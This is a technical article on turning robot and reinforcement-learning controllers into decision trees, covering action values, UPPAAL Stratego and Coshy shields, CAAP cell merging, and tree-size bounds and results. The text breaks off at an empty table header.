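# Converting Robot Controllers into Decision Trees for Verification and Interpretability

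## Controllers, action values and decision trees

A robot controller is a rule that gives an action for every state the robot can be in. For example, it might make the robot brake at one position and speed and turn left at another. Software can now compute such rules from a model of the robot or by trial and error, but the result is usually unreadable. It may be a table with hundreds of thousands of rows, a set of numerical functions or a neural network. Converting the controller into a decision tree means rewriting the rule as a branching series of simple comparisons, with an action at the end of each path. Researchers in formal verification, who prove properties of systems mathematically, usually call a controller a "strategy", while researchers in reinforcement learning call it a "policy".

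### The model and the controller

Most of this work describes the robot and its surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and every action available there. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a robot on a hillside moves over a grid in the four compass directions and has to reach a spot in need of repair while avoiding obstacles. Whatever move it makes, there is a 10% chance that it slides south instead. Each state is a pair of coordinates, x and y. On a real machine, a state might be a longer list of positions, speeds and temperatures.

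A controller, written π, assigns an action to each state. We compare controllers by an objective, which in the hillside example is the probability of reaching the repair site safely. In other problems it is the sum of rewards or penalties along the way. The value of a controller is the expected result from the initial state. A controller is optimal if no other has a better value, and ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best. For most objectives, a controller that depends only on the current state is good enough. Some tasks, such as fetching a parcel and then delivering it, also need memory, which designers can add to the state as another variable.

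### Action values and the greedy choice

The per-action value function, or Q-function, splits a controller's value up by the next action. Q(s,a) is the expected total reward if the robot takes action a in state s and follows the controller π from then on:

Q(s,a) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ], starting in s with action a, then following π

Here Rᵢ is the reward at step i, E stands for the average over the random transitions, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. For a fixed action, Q is an ordinary function of the state, so a robot with four moves has four of these functions. The greedy controller takes, in each state, the action whose function is highest there:

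π′(s) = argmax over a of Q(s,a)

"Argmax" means the action at which the maximum occurs. The greedy controller is guaranteed to be at least as good as π in every state, as *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) states. Under certain conditions, alternating between computing Q and choosing greedily leads to an optimal controller.

Some tools use costs instead of rewards, so the greedy choice is the action with the lowest value (the argmin). UPPAAL Stratego, which synthesises and learns controllers, works this way. *Teaching Stratego to Play Ball* (Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) explains the tool's learning algorithms with a toy problem about a clock. The clock reads between 0 and 10, and the task is to get it past 9. Action a resets the clock to 0 at no cost, while action b leaves it unchanged and costs 15. After either action, the clock advances to a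 random point between its current reading and 10, at a cost of 2 per unit of time.

Action a always restarts from 0, so its expected cost is the same at every reading. The expected cost of b falls as the reading rises, because the random jump gets shorter and is more likely to land beyond 9. The greedy controller switches from a to b where the two expected costs are equal. The learning algorithms put this switch at a reading of 4.8, which gives an expected cost of about 48.16, compared with 81.73 for choosing at random.

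So one comparison, "is the clock at most 4.8?", can replace two functions over a continuous range. Conversion into a tree exploits the fact that the controller depends only on which Q-value is lowest, not on how large the values are, and that the same action may have the lowest Q-value over long stretches of the state space.

### Where controllers come from

Formal synthesis computes a controller from a model and a specification. One version treats the task as a game in which the controller chooses the actions and the environment determines everything else. A winning strategy reaches the objective whatever the environment does, and Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Strategy Representation by Decision Trees in Reactive Synthesis* that this strategy is the controller. If the environment behaves randomly rather than adversarially, a probabilistic model checker such as Storm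 or PRISM can compute an optimal controller from the MDP. Both methods typically produce a lookup table with a row for each state.

A table can't list every state of a system whose positions and speeds vary continuously, so tools for such systems divide the state space into a grid of rectangular cells and store one entry per cell. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2025) does this for a bouncing ball that a player has to keep in motion. Every tenth of a second, the player chooses whether to hit the ball, and in many cells both choices are safe. A controller that allows several actions in a state is called permissive. A shield is a permissive controller that allows only actions after which the robot can still stay safe.

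A shield does not determine which safe action is best. UPPAAL's *Syntax of Strategy Queries* documents the commands for a common workflow: compute a permissive safe strategy, refine it by minimising an expected cost, and save a strategy to a file.

That refinement step already uses reinforcement learning, the other source of controllers. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a class of methods for sequential decision tasks in which an agent interacts with an environment to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates the Q-functions from sampled runs.

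The form of the result depends on how the method stores its estimates. Jaeger and colleagues divide the state space into regions separately for each action and store one estimated cost per region, so the regions can differ between actions. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to represent the Q-functions or the controller itself.

### The decision tree

In a decision tree for a controller, each inner node holds a test and has exactly two children, and each leaf holds an action, or a set of actions if the controller is permissive. The tree is axis-aligned if every test compares one state variable with a constant, as in x ≤ 2. To find the action for a state, one starts at the root and moves to the left child if the test is true or the right child if it is false, until reaching a leaf.

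*dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) describes a decision tree for a building with ten rooms and heaters in two of them. A state is a list of the ten room temperatures. In one example state, the temperatures rise in steps of 0.1 from 20.1 degrees in the first room to 21.0 in the tenth, so the second room is at 20.2. The root compares the second room's temperature with 20.625. It is lower, so the path goes left, and one more comparison leads to a leaf labelled (1,1), which means both heaters are on. The tree has seven nodes, made up of three tests and four leaves, while the original controller was a table of 52,488 state-action pairs. The tree is this small only because the software also chose one allowed action for each state, a step called determinisation.

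Each test on the way to a leaf sets an upper or lower bound on one variable. The states that reach a leaf therefore form a box (a rectangle in two dimensions), and the leaves' boxes together fill the state space without overlapping. The action at a leaf may be unavailable in part of that leaf's box. In that case, Kinská and colleagues let the robot choose at random among the available actions, so the tree does not have to specify where each action is possible.

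An axis-aligned tree has to approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase of small boxes. The boundary between braking and not braking is slanted, for example, when the right moment to brake depends on speed and distance together. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) describes axis-aligned tests as the easiest kind and the least expressive. For a cruise control that must never hit the car in front, standard tree-building methods produced a tree with 987 nodes. Tests derived from the equations of motion reduced it to 11, but a person had to supply the physics.

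Tree size normally means the total number of nodes, including leaves, and depth means the length of the longest path from root to leaf. Finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, so exact search is impractical on large problems and most tools build trees with heuristics.

### Tables, decision diagrams and neural networks

A lookup table is the simplest way to store a controller and loses no information, but it is large. The table for the cruise control has 300,000 lines and takes up 418 MB.

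Engineers have traditionally compressed such tables into binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD also leads from a root through a series of tests to a result, but each test concerns a single bit, every path goes through the bits in the same order, and identical parts of the diagram are merged. The BDD for the cruise control has 1,448 nodes, not hugely more than the standard tree's 987, but it is harder to read because every number in the state must first be converted into bits. Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) note in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* that a comparison as simple as "temperature at most 19" then takes at least five decisions. A bad bit order can also make the diagram much larger, and finding the best order is again NP-complete. A decision tree can test different variables in different branches, and the software that builds it can ignore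 states that never occur.

On a standard set of benchmarks, Chakraborty and colleagues found that trees were 73% smaller on average than bit-level BDDs, counting only the nodes that hold tests. In three cases, including the ten-room heating problem, the tree was larger. Merging identical parts is the one thing BDDs can do that trees can't. If the same sub-rule applies in two branches, a tree has to contain it twice. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore built a hybrid diagram that uses the tree's readable comparisons and still merges identical parts. It was 77% smaller than the BDDs, which is a modest gain over trees, and I don't expect it to replace trees.

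A neural network can represent a controller even when there are far too many states to list in a table, and much of recent reinforcement learning depends on this. Topin, Milani and colleagues explain in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* that such a controller is difficult to inspect directly because its thousands to millions of parameters interact in complex, non-linear ways. Such controllers are also hard to verify. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) cite the result that verifying neural networks is NP-hard, and they convert their networks into decision trees for that reason.

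### Aims and costs

People convert controllers in order to read them, to prove things about them and to run them on small hardware.

Reading a decision tree can quickly reveal useful information about a controller or model. From the seven-node heating tree, Ashok and colleagues could see that the building needed temperature sensors in only two of its ten rooms. A small tree for the cruise control showed the car slowing down when the car in front was far away, which exposed a bug in the model. Trees are also useful for proofs because they consist of a limited number of simple comparisons, which a model checker can process along with a model of the robot. They suit embedded devices, which may have only a few kilobytes of memory, because a tree translates directly into nested if-else statements in C.

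The drawbacks of conversion are lost accuracy and growth in size, and avoiding one tends to cause the other. Farooq and Iqbal trained neural controllers for teams of five to seven drones and fitted a tree to each drone's controller. With a maximum depth of 15, the trees gave the same action as the networks in 97.9% of sampled cases, but each had about 1,800 inner nodes, rising to about 4,200 at depth 20. A model checker can handle a tree of this size, but a person can hardly understand the whole tree, even though any single path through it is easy to follow.

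### Exact and approximate conversion

An exact conversion produces a tree that gives the same action, or the same set of allowed actions, as the original controller in every state the controller covers. Any guarantee proved for the controller therefore holds for the tree without a new proof. Machine learning practitioners normally avoid a perfect fit, because a tree that fits its training data perfectly has probably picked up noise and will do worse on new data. Brázdil and colleagues insist on a perfect fit because a synthesised controller contains no noise and a single wrong move may lose the game.

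An exact conversion also copies any faults in the original controller. Brorholt and colleagues convert their shields exactly, but their software uses simulation to estimate which cells the system can reach, and simulation can miss rare events. Any resulting error in the grid also appears in the tree.

An approximate conversion lets some decisions change, usually for the sake of a smaller tree. One way to measure the damage is fidelity, the figure behind the 97.9% above:

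fidelity = (sampled states in which tree and controller give the same action) ÷ (all sampled states)

The other way is to compare values, as *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) does for a robot in a slippery maze, where each move has a 10% chance of ending in the wrong neighbouring cell. The optimal controller needs 12.8 steps on average to reach the exit, and no tree of depth less than 4 can represent it. The best tree of depth 2 needs 13.3 steps. It makes wrong moves in an awkward corner of the maze, but it mostly steers the robot away from that corner, so the average rises by only half a step.

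The two measures can differ widely, as in the hillside robot example. An exact tree for the robot's optimal controller has 33 nodes. Kinská and colleagues cut this to 21 without losing any value, partly by leaving out states that the robot never reaches under that controller. Allowing a loss of 0.001 in the probability of success reduces the tree to five nodes. The robot then goes up to the top edge, right to the border, and down. This is slightly riskier than the optimal controller because a robot heading uphill may slide back repeatedly and end up in an obstacle.

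Fidelity would count every changed decision in these trees as an error, including the harmless ones. It can also understate serious errors, since a tree that agrees with the controller almost everywhere may differ in the few states where a mistake is disastrous. Topin and colleagues warn that a tree fitted to a trained network can be arbitrarily worse than the network. A high fidelity score does not rule this out, so detecting it requires testing the tree itself, in simulation or with a model checker.

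## Combining one value function per action into a single tree

A single tree can exactly reproduce the greedy choice among several Q-functions if each Q-function is constant on boxes. A table over discrete states meets this condition because each state is its own box. With continuous positions and speeds, the condition holds if the learner stores one value per box. UPPAAL Stratego, for example, learns the boxes along with their values, and it defines the boxes with the same kind of comparison a decision tree uses.

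### How Stratego divides the state space

The algorithms of Jaeger and colleagues give each action its own partition of the state space into boxes. Each partition starts as a single box covering the whole space, which the algorithms then split step by step. For the bouncing ball, this produces two maps over height and velocity, one showing the expected cost of hitting the ball and the other the expected cost of leaving it alone.

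Stratego learns from simulated runs. After each run it works backwards from the last step to the first. At each step, it takes the partition of the action a that the run used, finds the box containing the state, and updates that box's value:

Q(box, a) ← (1 − 1/F) · Q(box, a) + (1/F) · (cost of the step + lowest Q-value in the next state)

F counts the visits to the box, up to a cap, which Jaeger and colleagues set at 2. The first sample therefore sets the value, and each later sample moves the value halfway towards that sample. This helps the values adapt when the boxes change, but it also keeps them noisy. If the samples were independent, a stored value would be about as reliable as an average of three of them. A related method, M-learning, makes fuller use of old samples by estimating costs and transition probabilities and computing the Q-values from those estimates.

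For every box, Stratego also keeps one candidate split per variable (x ≤ b against x > b) and records the mean, variance and number of the samples on each side. After each update, it compares the means of the two sides with a test modelled on the t-test, and runs a second test, modelled on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, that also detects differences in spread. Because the sampled values fluctuate a lot and successive samples depend on each other, Stratego splits a box only once enough significant results have accumulated, with older ones counting for less. If several variables qualify, it picks one at random. Each half then takes the mean of its own samples as its value.

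Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are heuristics, since the samples violate the usual statistical assumptions. Their convergence proof covers a simpler case, where all actions share one partition that gets finer everywhere. In that case, if the task has a limited number of steps and the transition and cost functions are continuous, upper and lower bounds on the best expected cost converge to the true value. Whether the online splitting converges is an open question.

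Coarse boxes can be very inaccurate. Jaeger and colleagues divide the clock example into three boxes, with edges at 5 and 9, which gives bounds of 23.6 and 152 on the best expected cost. The learned controller achieves about 48. But the boxes Stratego learned in the experiments worked well. With one bouncing ball and 10,000 training runs, the median cost was 40 for Q-learning and 39 for M-learning, compared with 160 for the best of the tool's older algorithms. With three balls, the median costs were 128, 250 and 9,283, respectively.

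### What the strategy file contains

Stratego has been able to export learned controllers since February 2019, according to UPPAAL's version history. It saves them in JSON, a plain-text data format, with a header that maps the file's contents to the model. Stratego could not load these files at first, but UPPAAL's current documentation describes a command for loading them.

The rest of the layout is poorly documented. UPPAAL's *File Formats* covers models, queries and simulation traces, but not strategies. Anyone writing a converter can start from the open-source library for parsing strategies that Jaeger and colleagues released with their algorithms. The converter needs the names of the actions and variables, the boxes and values for each action, and whether lower or higher values are better. This last detail is easy to get wrong. Stratego minimises cost, so a converter that picks the action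 with the highest value will pick the worst action in every state.

The user can also limit which variables appear in the tree's tests, by listing those the controller may depend on in the query that starts the learning. For the bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues listed only velocity and position, leaving out the clock and the running cost.

One way to get a single tree is to ignore the boxes, list the chosen action for every state and fit a tree to the list. Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019) did this for a cruise controller in *SOS*, replacing a list of almost 6 million entries with a tree of about 2,713 nodes. Working directly with the boxes avoids building the list.

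### Overlaying the partitions

The exact conversion takes five steps:

1. For each variable, collect the constants at which any action's partition has an edge, and sort them. Together they cut the state space into a grid.
2. In each grid cell, look up the value of every action. No box edge runs through the inside of a cell, so each action has a single value there.
3. Label the cell with the best action.
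4. Merge neighbouring cells that have the same label and together form a box. CAAP, the algorithm of Brorholt and colleagues, is one way to do this.
5. Build the tree by choosing a test, dividing the boxes between its two branches and repeating the process in each branch until all the boxes there have the same label.

Suppose a robot is driving towards an obstacle at distance d with speed v, and can either go or brake. Higher values are better in this example. Going is worth 8 if d is at least 4. Closer in, it is worth 4.5 if v is below 1 and −5 if not. Braking is worth 5 if d is below 2 and 4 otherwise. The partition for "go" has an edge at d = 4 and another at v = 1, while the partition for "brake" has a single edge at d = 2. Overlaying them gives three ranges of distance and two of speed, so there are six cells:

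| Distance | Speed | Q(go) | Q(brake) | Best action | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d < 2 | v < 1 | 4.5 | 5 | brake | 0.5 |
| d < 2 | v ≥ 1 | −5 | 5 | brake | 10 |
| 2 ≤ d < 4 | v < 1 | 4.5 | 4 | go | 0.5 |
| 2 ≤ d < 4 | v ≥ 1 | −5 | 4 | brake | 9 |
| d ≥ 4 | v < 1 | 8 | 4 | go | 4 |
| d ≥ 4 | v ≥ 1 | 8 | 4 | go | 4 |

The two cells with d ≥ 4 merge, and so do the two fast cells with d < 4. That leaves four boxes, which fit into this tree:

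```
if d < 4:
    if v < 1:
        if d < 2: brake
        else:     go
    else: brake
else: go
```

The tree has seven nodes. No smaller tree is exact, because each of the three constants separates two neighbouring cells with different best actions and therefore needs a test.

Dropping the test d < 2 and letting the robot go in all slow states with d < 4 gives a tree with five nodes. Its action is wrong only in slow states close to the obstacle, where going is worth 4.5 and braking 5, so it loses 0.5 of action value there. This loss can add up, because Q(go) is the value of going once and then returning to the original controller, whereas the smaller tree may output "go" again at the next step and lose another 0.5. Bounds on the total loss must account for repeated visits to these states.

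An even smaller tree, with only three nodes, has the same worst loss per step. It makes the robot brake whenever d < 4 and go otherwise, which loses 0.5 in slow states with d between 2 and 4 and nothing elsewhere. Which of the two simplified trees is better overall depends on how often the robot visits the states that each one gets wrong. Someone who cares more about collisions than delays would presumably choose the three-node tree, since its only mistake is to brake too early.

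### Grafting one tree onto another

The grid is not strictly necessary, because an action's splits already form a binary tree with a value at each leaf. Each split in Stratego uses a single comparison to replace one box with two. In the example, the value tree for "go" has three leaves (8, 4.5 and −5) and the one for "brake" has two (5 and 4).

Grafting replaces each leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second. Each path through the combined tree follows the tests for "go", then those for "brake", and ends at a leaf with both values. Impossible branches are then removed. For instance, d < 2 can never be true below d ≥ 4, so that test and its true branch are removed. Each remaining leaf is labelled with its better action, and any test whose two branches end in the same action is removed. Grafting "brake" onto "go" produces the same seven-node tree as the grid. Grafting "go" onto "brake"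 also produces seven nodes, but with d < 2 at the root.

Much of the copying is avoidable. Braking is always worth between 4 and 5, so the leaf where going is worth 8 can become "go", and the leaf where it is worth −5 can become "brake". Only the leaf where going is worth 4.5 needs the test from the braking tree.

The method comes from structured dynamic programming, a family of algorithms for solving MDPs whose states consist of many separate features. Craig Boutilier, Richard Dearden and Moisés Goldszmidt set it out in *Exploiting Structure in Policy Construction* (1995). Their algorithm stores the value function as a tree instead of listing every state. It computes a value tree for each action, then merges these trees by grafting, keeping the best value at each leaf. The tree of best actions is the improved controller, and the algorithm repeats the process until the controller stops changing.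 The aim was to make large problems solvable, and the compact controller was a by-product. The trees' growth was a problem from the start, and in *Approximate Value Trees in Structured Dynamic Programming* (1996), Boutilier and Dearden kept them small by pruning them and storing a range of possible values at each leaf.

### How large the result can get

A line with n cuts has n + 1 pieces. If t(a,i) is the number of constants with which action a's partition compares variable i, then

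number of grid cells ≤ product over variables i of (1 + sum over actions a of t(a,i))

For the robot this is (1 + 2) × (1 + 1) = 6. The actual number is lower when two actions share a constant. For grafting, if L(a) is the number of leaves in action a's value tree, then

number of leaves after grafting ≤ product over actions a of L(a)

which for the robot is 3 × 2 = 6 as well.

The two bounds usually differ enormously, because the bound for the grid grows quickly with the number of variables, while the bound for grafting grows quickly with the number of actions. Suppose there are three actions and five variables, and each action's partition uses 20 constants per variable. The grid can then have 61⁵ cells, about 845 million. If each constant appears in only one test, each value tree has 101 leaves, and grafting produces at most 101³ leaves, about 1.03 million. With ten actions and two variables,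 grafting can have the larger bound. Ten value trees with ten leaves each have 90 tests in total. If these are split evenly between the two variables, the grid has at most 46² = 2,116 cells, while the bound for grafting is ten billion leaves.

Deleting impossible branches keeps a grafted tree much smaller than the bound on grafting allows. Every remaining leaf contains at least one grid cell, and no two leaves share a cell, so the tree never has more leaves than the grid has cells. A converter should therefore delete impossible branches after each graft, before the next graft multiplies them. In the ten-action case, this keeps the tree at or below 2,116 leaves throughout.

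The grid still has the advantage that the software can choose any test for the root once the cells are labeled. A grafted tree keeps the test order of the value trees. Stratego chose those tests to separate high costs from low ones, so they may be poor at separating one action from another.

### Discarded values, ties and unvisited states

The finished tree contains no values. In the example, the robot brakes at close range whether it is slow or fast, but the margin is 0.5 in the slow case and 10 in the fast one. The tree treats these two decisions alike, so someone who has only the tree can't tell which tests could be removed with little loss. It also gives no second choice if the best action is unavailable, for example because a motor has failed or a shield added after the conversion blocks it. It makes sense to keep the Q-functions even if only the tree runs on the robot.

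When two actions have exactly the same value, Stratego chooses between them at random. A converter that did this separately for each cell could produce a checkerboard of labels and a very large tree. It is better to record both actions and choose between them during the merging step, when one may match the neighbouring cells. If the values are correct, this choice does not worsen the controller's performance.

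Near-ties are more of a problem with learned values, since a few unusual samples can reverse them. Goorden, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds*, used Stratego's Q-learning to control the outlet valve of a Danish pond, choosing one of three settings each hour. In simulations that began at the lowest water level, the controller switched back and forth between the low and medium settings for about a day, apparently to produce a flow between the two. The Q-values of these settings are probably close in such states, and an exact tree would reproduce every small reversal. Goorden and colleagues left converting their controllers into decision trees for future work.

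States that the learner never visited need more care. In Stratego, a box that no sample has updated keeps its default value of 0. Where costs are never negative, 0 is the best possible value, so the greedy controller prefers an action with no data. This encourages exploration during training but is dangerous in a finished controller. Such boxes should be rare, since Stratego splits a box only when it has data from both halves. Boxes with samples in one corner and none elsewhere are probably more common. The whole box then has the value of that corner, and the converted tree does not show which cells had data.

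One remedy is to record how many times training visited each cell and let unvisited cells take whichever label makes the tree smallest. This is harmless for cells the robot can't reach. But if training merely missed a cell, the robot may take an arbitrary action there, so a cautious default such as braking is better, even though it may add nodes.

### Slanted boundaries

When Q-functions are smooth, the states where two of them are equal form a line or curve that rarely runs parallel to an axis. An axis-aligned tree can follow it only in steps, and any box that it crosses assigns the wrong action on one side of the boundary.

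Consider a unit square with the boundary along its diagonal. A tree can divide the square into n vertical strips and split each strip once, at the height where the diagonal passes through its middle. This takes n − 1 tests to find the strip and n tests within the strips, so the tree has 4n − 1 nodes, including leaves. It picks the wrong action in 1/(4n) of the square. Ten strips need 39 nodes and get 2.5% of the states wrong, while a hundred strips need 399 nodes and get 0.25% wrong. With more variables, the tree grows faster as the error shrinks, because halving the error with k variables multiplies the number of boxes by about 2ᵏ⁻¹.

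Performance drops less than one would expect from these percentages, because the mistakes all lie next to the boundary, where the two actions are almost equally good. If the margin grows in proportion to the distance from the diagonal, doubling the number of strips halves the share of wrong decisions but cuts the average loss per decision to a quarter. This argument fails where a value drops suddenly. In the go/brake example, a fast robot that goes when it should brake loses at least 9, even if it is only just inside the region where braking is right.

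Using a separate partition for each action can make the greedy choice switch more often. Suppose that the true value of action a is x and that of action b is 0.8x + 0.5, where higher is better. Action b is better below x = 2.5 and action a is better above it, so one test is enough. Now replace each function with its average over intervals of length 1, with edges at 1, 2, 3 and so on for a, and at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on for b. Between 1.5 and 2, a has the value 1.5 and b has 2.1, so b wins. Between 2 and 2.5, a rises to 2.5 and wins. Between 2.5 and 3, b rises to 2.9 and wins again. From 0.5 to 4.5, the greedy choice changes seven times instead of once. No wrong choice loses more than 0.3 in true value, but an exact conversion has to include them all. If both actions used the same intervals, there would be only one switch.

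A change of variables can sometimes straighten the boundary. Brorholt and colleagues replaced the bouncing ball's height with its mechanical energy, which combines height and speed. Their original shield needed a grid of 1.43 million cells, which merged into 2,972 regions. With energy as a variable, 1,300 cells were enough, and they merged into 79 regions. Some of that reduction comes from using a coarser grid, but in the original variables a coarser grid makes the shield less permissive and can leave no safe action at all. Tests on weighted sums of variables can also follow a slanted line directly. Both methods shrink the tree because one test can replace several, but the tests are harder to interpret. A person reading "energy below 40" has to work out which heights and speeds that covers.

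## Merging grid cells into a smaller tree

Overlaying the partitions of several actions produces a grid in which many neighbouring cells have the same label. A shield computed on a regular grid already has this form, often with over a million cells. Brorholt and colleagues built UPPAAL Coshy to compute such shields and a separate program, CAAP ("Coarsify Axis-Aligned Partitionings"), to merge the cells into larger boxes and store them as a decision tree. The user saves the shield to a file, runs CAAP on it and loads the smaller version back into UPPAAL. UPPAAL's *Academic Licenses* lists a second version of Coshy from May 2026, which is free for academic use only.

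### Computing the shield

The user gives Coshy a safety property and a grid. For the bouncing ball, the property is that the ball never comes to rest. The grid divides velocity (−13 to 13) into 1,300 intervals and height (0 to 11) into 550. A third variable records whether the ball is in the air or has stopped, so the grid has 1,300 × 550 × 2 = 1,430,000 cells.

Every extra variable multiplies the number of cells. Omitting variables reduces that number, but UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis* warns that it may produce an invalid strategy. Coshy gives each omitted variable its initial value whenever it simulates the system. This is harmless for the ball's running cost, which does not affect safety, and for the player's clock, which always reads 0 when the player has to choose.

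Coshy then uses simulation to estimate which cells each action can lead to, because no algorithm can compute this exactly for every system that mixes continuous motion with sudden jumps. It places evenly spaced sample states in each cell, n along each continuous variable, and simulates every action from every sample state until the next decision. It runs each simulation m times to capture random outcomes. If any simulation of action a from cell C ends in cell C′, Coshy records a transition from C to C′ under a. For the ball, n is 3 and m is 1, so each cell has nine sample states and requires 18 simulations.

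The rest is a game in which the controller picks an action and the environment picks any of the recorded next cells. Coshy solves it by elimination:

1. Keep every cell whose sample states all satisfy the safety property.
2. Remove each cell in which no action leads only to cells that are still there.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

In each surviving cell, the shield allows every action that leads only to surviving cells.

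Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at distance d, measured in whole cells. At each step it either brakes, which lowers its speed s by 1, or holds its speed. It then moves s cells forward and crashes if d falls to 0 or below. At d = 1 and s = 2, both actions end in a crash, so the first round removes this cell. At d = 3 and s = 3, holding ends in a crash and braking leads to the cell just removed, so the second round removes this cell too. The third round removes d = 6 and s = 4, from which braking leads to d = 3 and s = 3. At d = 4 and s = 3, the robot can stop in time only if it brakes immediately, so the shield allows only braking. At d = 7 and s = 3, it allows both actions.

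The ball can also leave the grid, for example by falling faster than 13. Coshy sends all such runs to a single dummy cell, and the user decides whether that cell counts as safe. Counting it as safe makes the shield more permissive, while counting it as unsafe makes the shield also forbid hitting the ball when it is already moving very fast. By default, Coshy reports an error and leaves the user to resolve it.

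### Growing the boxes

For each variable, CAAP sorts the values of the cell edges into a list. It represents a box by a lower and an upper position in each list. CAAP starts the box from a single cell, giving priority to the lowest cells not yet covered, and grows it by moving only the upper positions.

At each step, CAAP picks a variable at random and extends the box by one place in that dimension. The larger box has to satisfy three rules:

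1. All its cells have the same set of allowed actions.
2. It does not overlap any box that CAAP has already finished.
3. It does not cut any region of the original partition in two. Whatever is left of a region must be a single box or nothing at all.

If the larger box breaks rule 1 or 2, CAAP undoes the step and stops growing the box in that dimension. Once the box can't grow in any dimension, CAAP moves on to another uncovered cell.

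The first two rules make the result correct, while the third prevents the number of regions from rising. A region stays whole if it loses a slice from one side, but splits in two if a strip is cut out of its middle. The third rule matters only when the input is already irregular, as it is when CAAP runs on its own earlier output, because on a regular grid a box always grows by whole cells.

If a step breaks rule 3, CAAP tries a larger one, which may still succeed. Suppose a box covers x from 0 to 4 and y from 0 to 3, and CAAP tries to raise its top edge to 4. Above it is a region covering x from 2 to 5 and y from 3 to 6. The new box would cut a corner out of this region and leave an L-shape, which is not a box. CAAP then tries to repair this by raising the top edge to 6, the far side of the region. The remaining part of the region is a box with x from 4 to 5, so the repair succeeds if the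 enlarged box also satisfies the other two rules. If the repair fails, CAAP stops growing the box in that dimension.

This procedure is greedy, and an early choice can spoil a later one. Take a grid of six cells:

```
top row:     brake   brake   go
bottom row:  go      brake   brake
```

When CAAP reaches the middle cell of the bottom row, it has to grow it either right or up. If it grows right, the four "brake" cells form two boxes, and the whole grid needs four boxes. If it grows up, the middle column becomes one box and the other two "brake" cells each become a separate box, so the grid needs five. CAAP chooses at random and never revisits the choice. It can even miss a larger box that contains the one it has, because a repair extends the box in only one dimension. Brorholt and colleagues accepted this to avoid searching through a huge number of combinations.

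### Turning the boxes into a tree

A list of boxes is slow to search while a robot is running, so the boxes have to go back into a tree. This can undo some of the merging. The root's test divides the entire state space, and its dividing line may run through boxes that CAAP has just put together. Sometimes no choice of tests avoids this, as in the following grid:

```
go      brake   brake
go      both    go
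brake   brake   go
```

The nine cells merge into five boxes, with four pairs arranged like a pinwheel around the centre cell. Every straight cut across the whole grid along cell edges splits one of the pairs, so the smallest exact tree has six leaves.

With two variables, the splitting never has to more than roughly double the number of pieces. *Exact Size of Binary Space Partitionings and Improved Rectangle Tiling Algorithms* (Berman, DasGupta and Muthukrishnan, 2002) proved that n rectangles that fill an area always have a tree of size at most 2n − 1, and *Lower bounds for the size of binary space partition of rectangles* (Liu, 2002) showed that some arrangements come close to this limit. With three variables, according to *Binary Space Partitions for 3D Subdivisions* (Hershberger and Suri), the worst case grows at least as fast as n^(4/3), so eight times as many boxes can require a tree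 sixteen times as large.

Those results concern the best possible tree, whereas CAAP's tree comes from a heuristic. At each node, the software looks for a test that cuts few boxes and leaves about the same number on each side. Brorholt and colleagues call the extra splits negligible compared with the reduction from merging.

They also run CAAP repeatedly, using each new tree as the next input. A later run can merge pieces that the previous tree had split, and its random choices may be better. Most of the reduction comes from the first run, and the size usually settles after a few more. It may keep changing because each run makes new random choices, but every version allows the same actions, so the user can keep the smallest.

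### Results on four models

Brorholt and colleagues tested the method on the ball and three other systems. One is a boost converter, a circuit that must keep its output voltage close to a target. Another is a random walk, in which a player must cover a certain distance before time runs out and can take fast or slow steps, but fast steps carry a higher penalty. The third is a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry.

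| Model | Cells | Regions after merging | Time to compute shield | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 s | 53 s |
| Boost converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

The ball's shield shrinks by a factor of 481, but half of its cells represent a ball that has already stopped. These cells are all unsafe and merge easily, and without them the factor is about 240. The factor also grows as the original grid gets finer. With two variables, halving the cell width quadruples the number of cells but only about doubles the number of boxes needed to follow a slanted boundary.

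The table counts regions, not nodes. A tree with one leaf for each of the ball's 2,972 regions has 5,943 nodes, which is far too large for a person to read. The tree for the random walk's 60 regions has 119 nodes, which is more manageable.

### Choosing better variables

Most of the remaining boxes follow slanted or curved boundaries, which CAAP can't straighten but a change of variables can. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an object that circles a round obstacle. The object stays at the same distance from the centre, so it never hits the obstacle. But on a coarse grid over x and y, every cell contains some state from which the object can reach a removed cell, so the elimination removes them all. If the grid uses angle and radius instead, the obstacle's edge is a straight line, the object's radius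 never changes, and the elimination stops immediately.

The bouncing ball's mechanical energy, with a mass of 1, height p and velocity v, is

E = 9.81p + ½v²

The ball's energy changes only when the ball bounces or the player hits it. The new grid uses energy and velocity, from which the software can recover the height. Energy and height would not work, because a rising ball and a falling one can have the same values of both. When Brorholt and colleagues tried that pair, every cell came out unsafe.

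The simulator still uses height and velocity, so Coshy converts each sample state to those variables, simulates the action and converts the result back to energy and velocity. The grid has 25 intervals of energy and 26 of velocity, again doubled for the stopped ball, which gives 1,300 cells. CAAP merged these into 79 regions. Coshy computed this shield in 5 seconds instead of 218.

The 2024 experiments, which used an earlier technique for shrinking the trees, give the sizes in nodes:

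| Model | New variables | Cells, old → new | Tree nodes, old → new |
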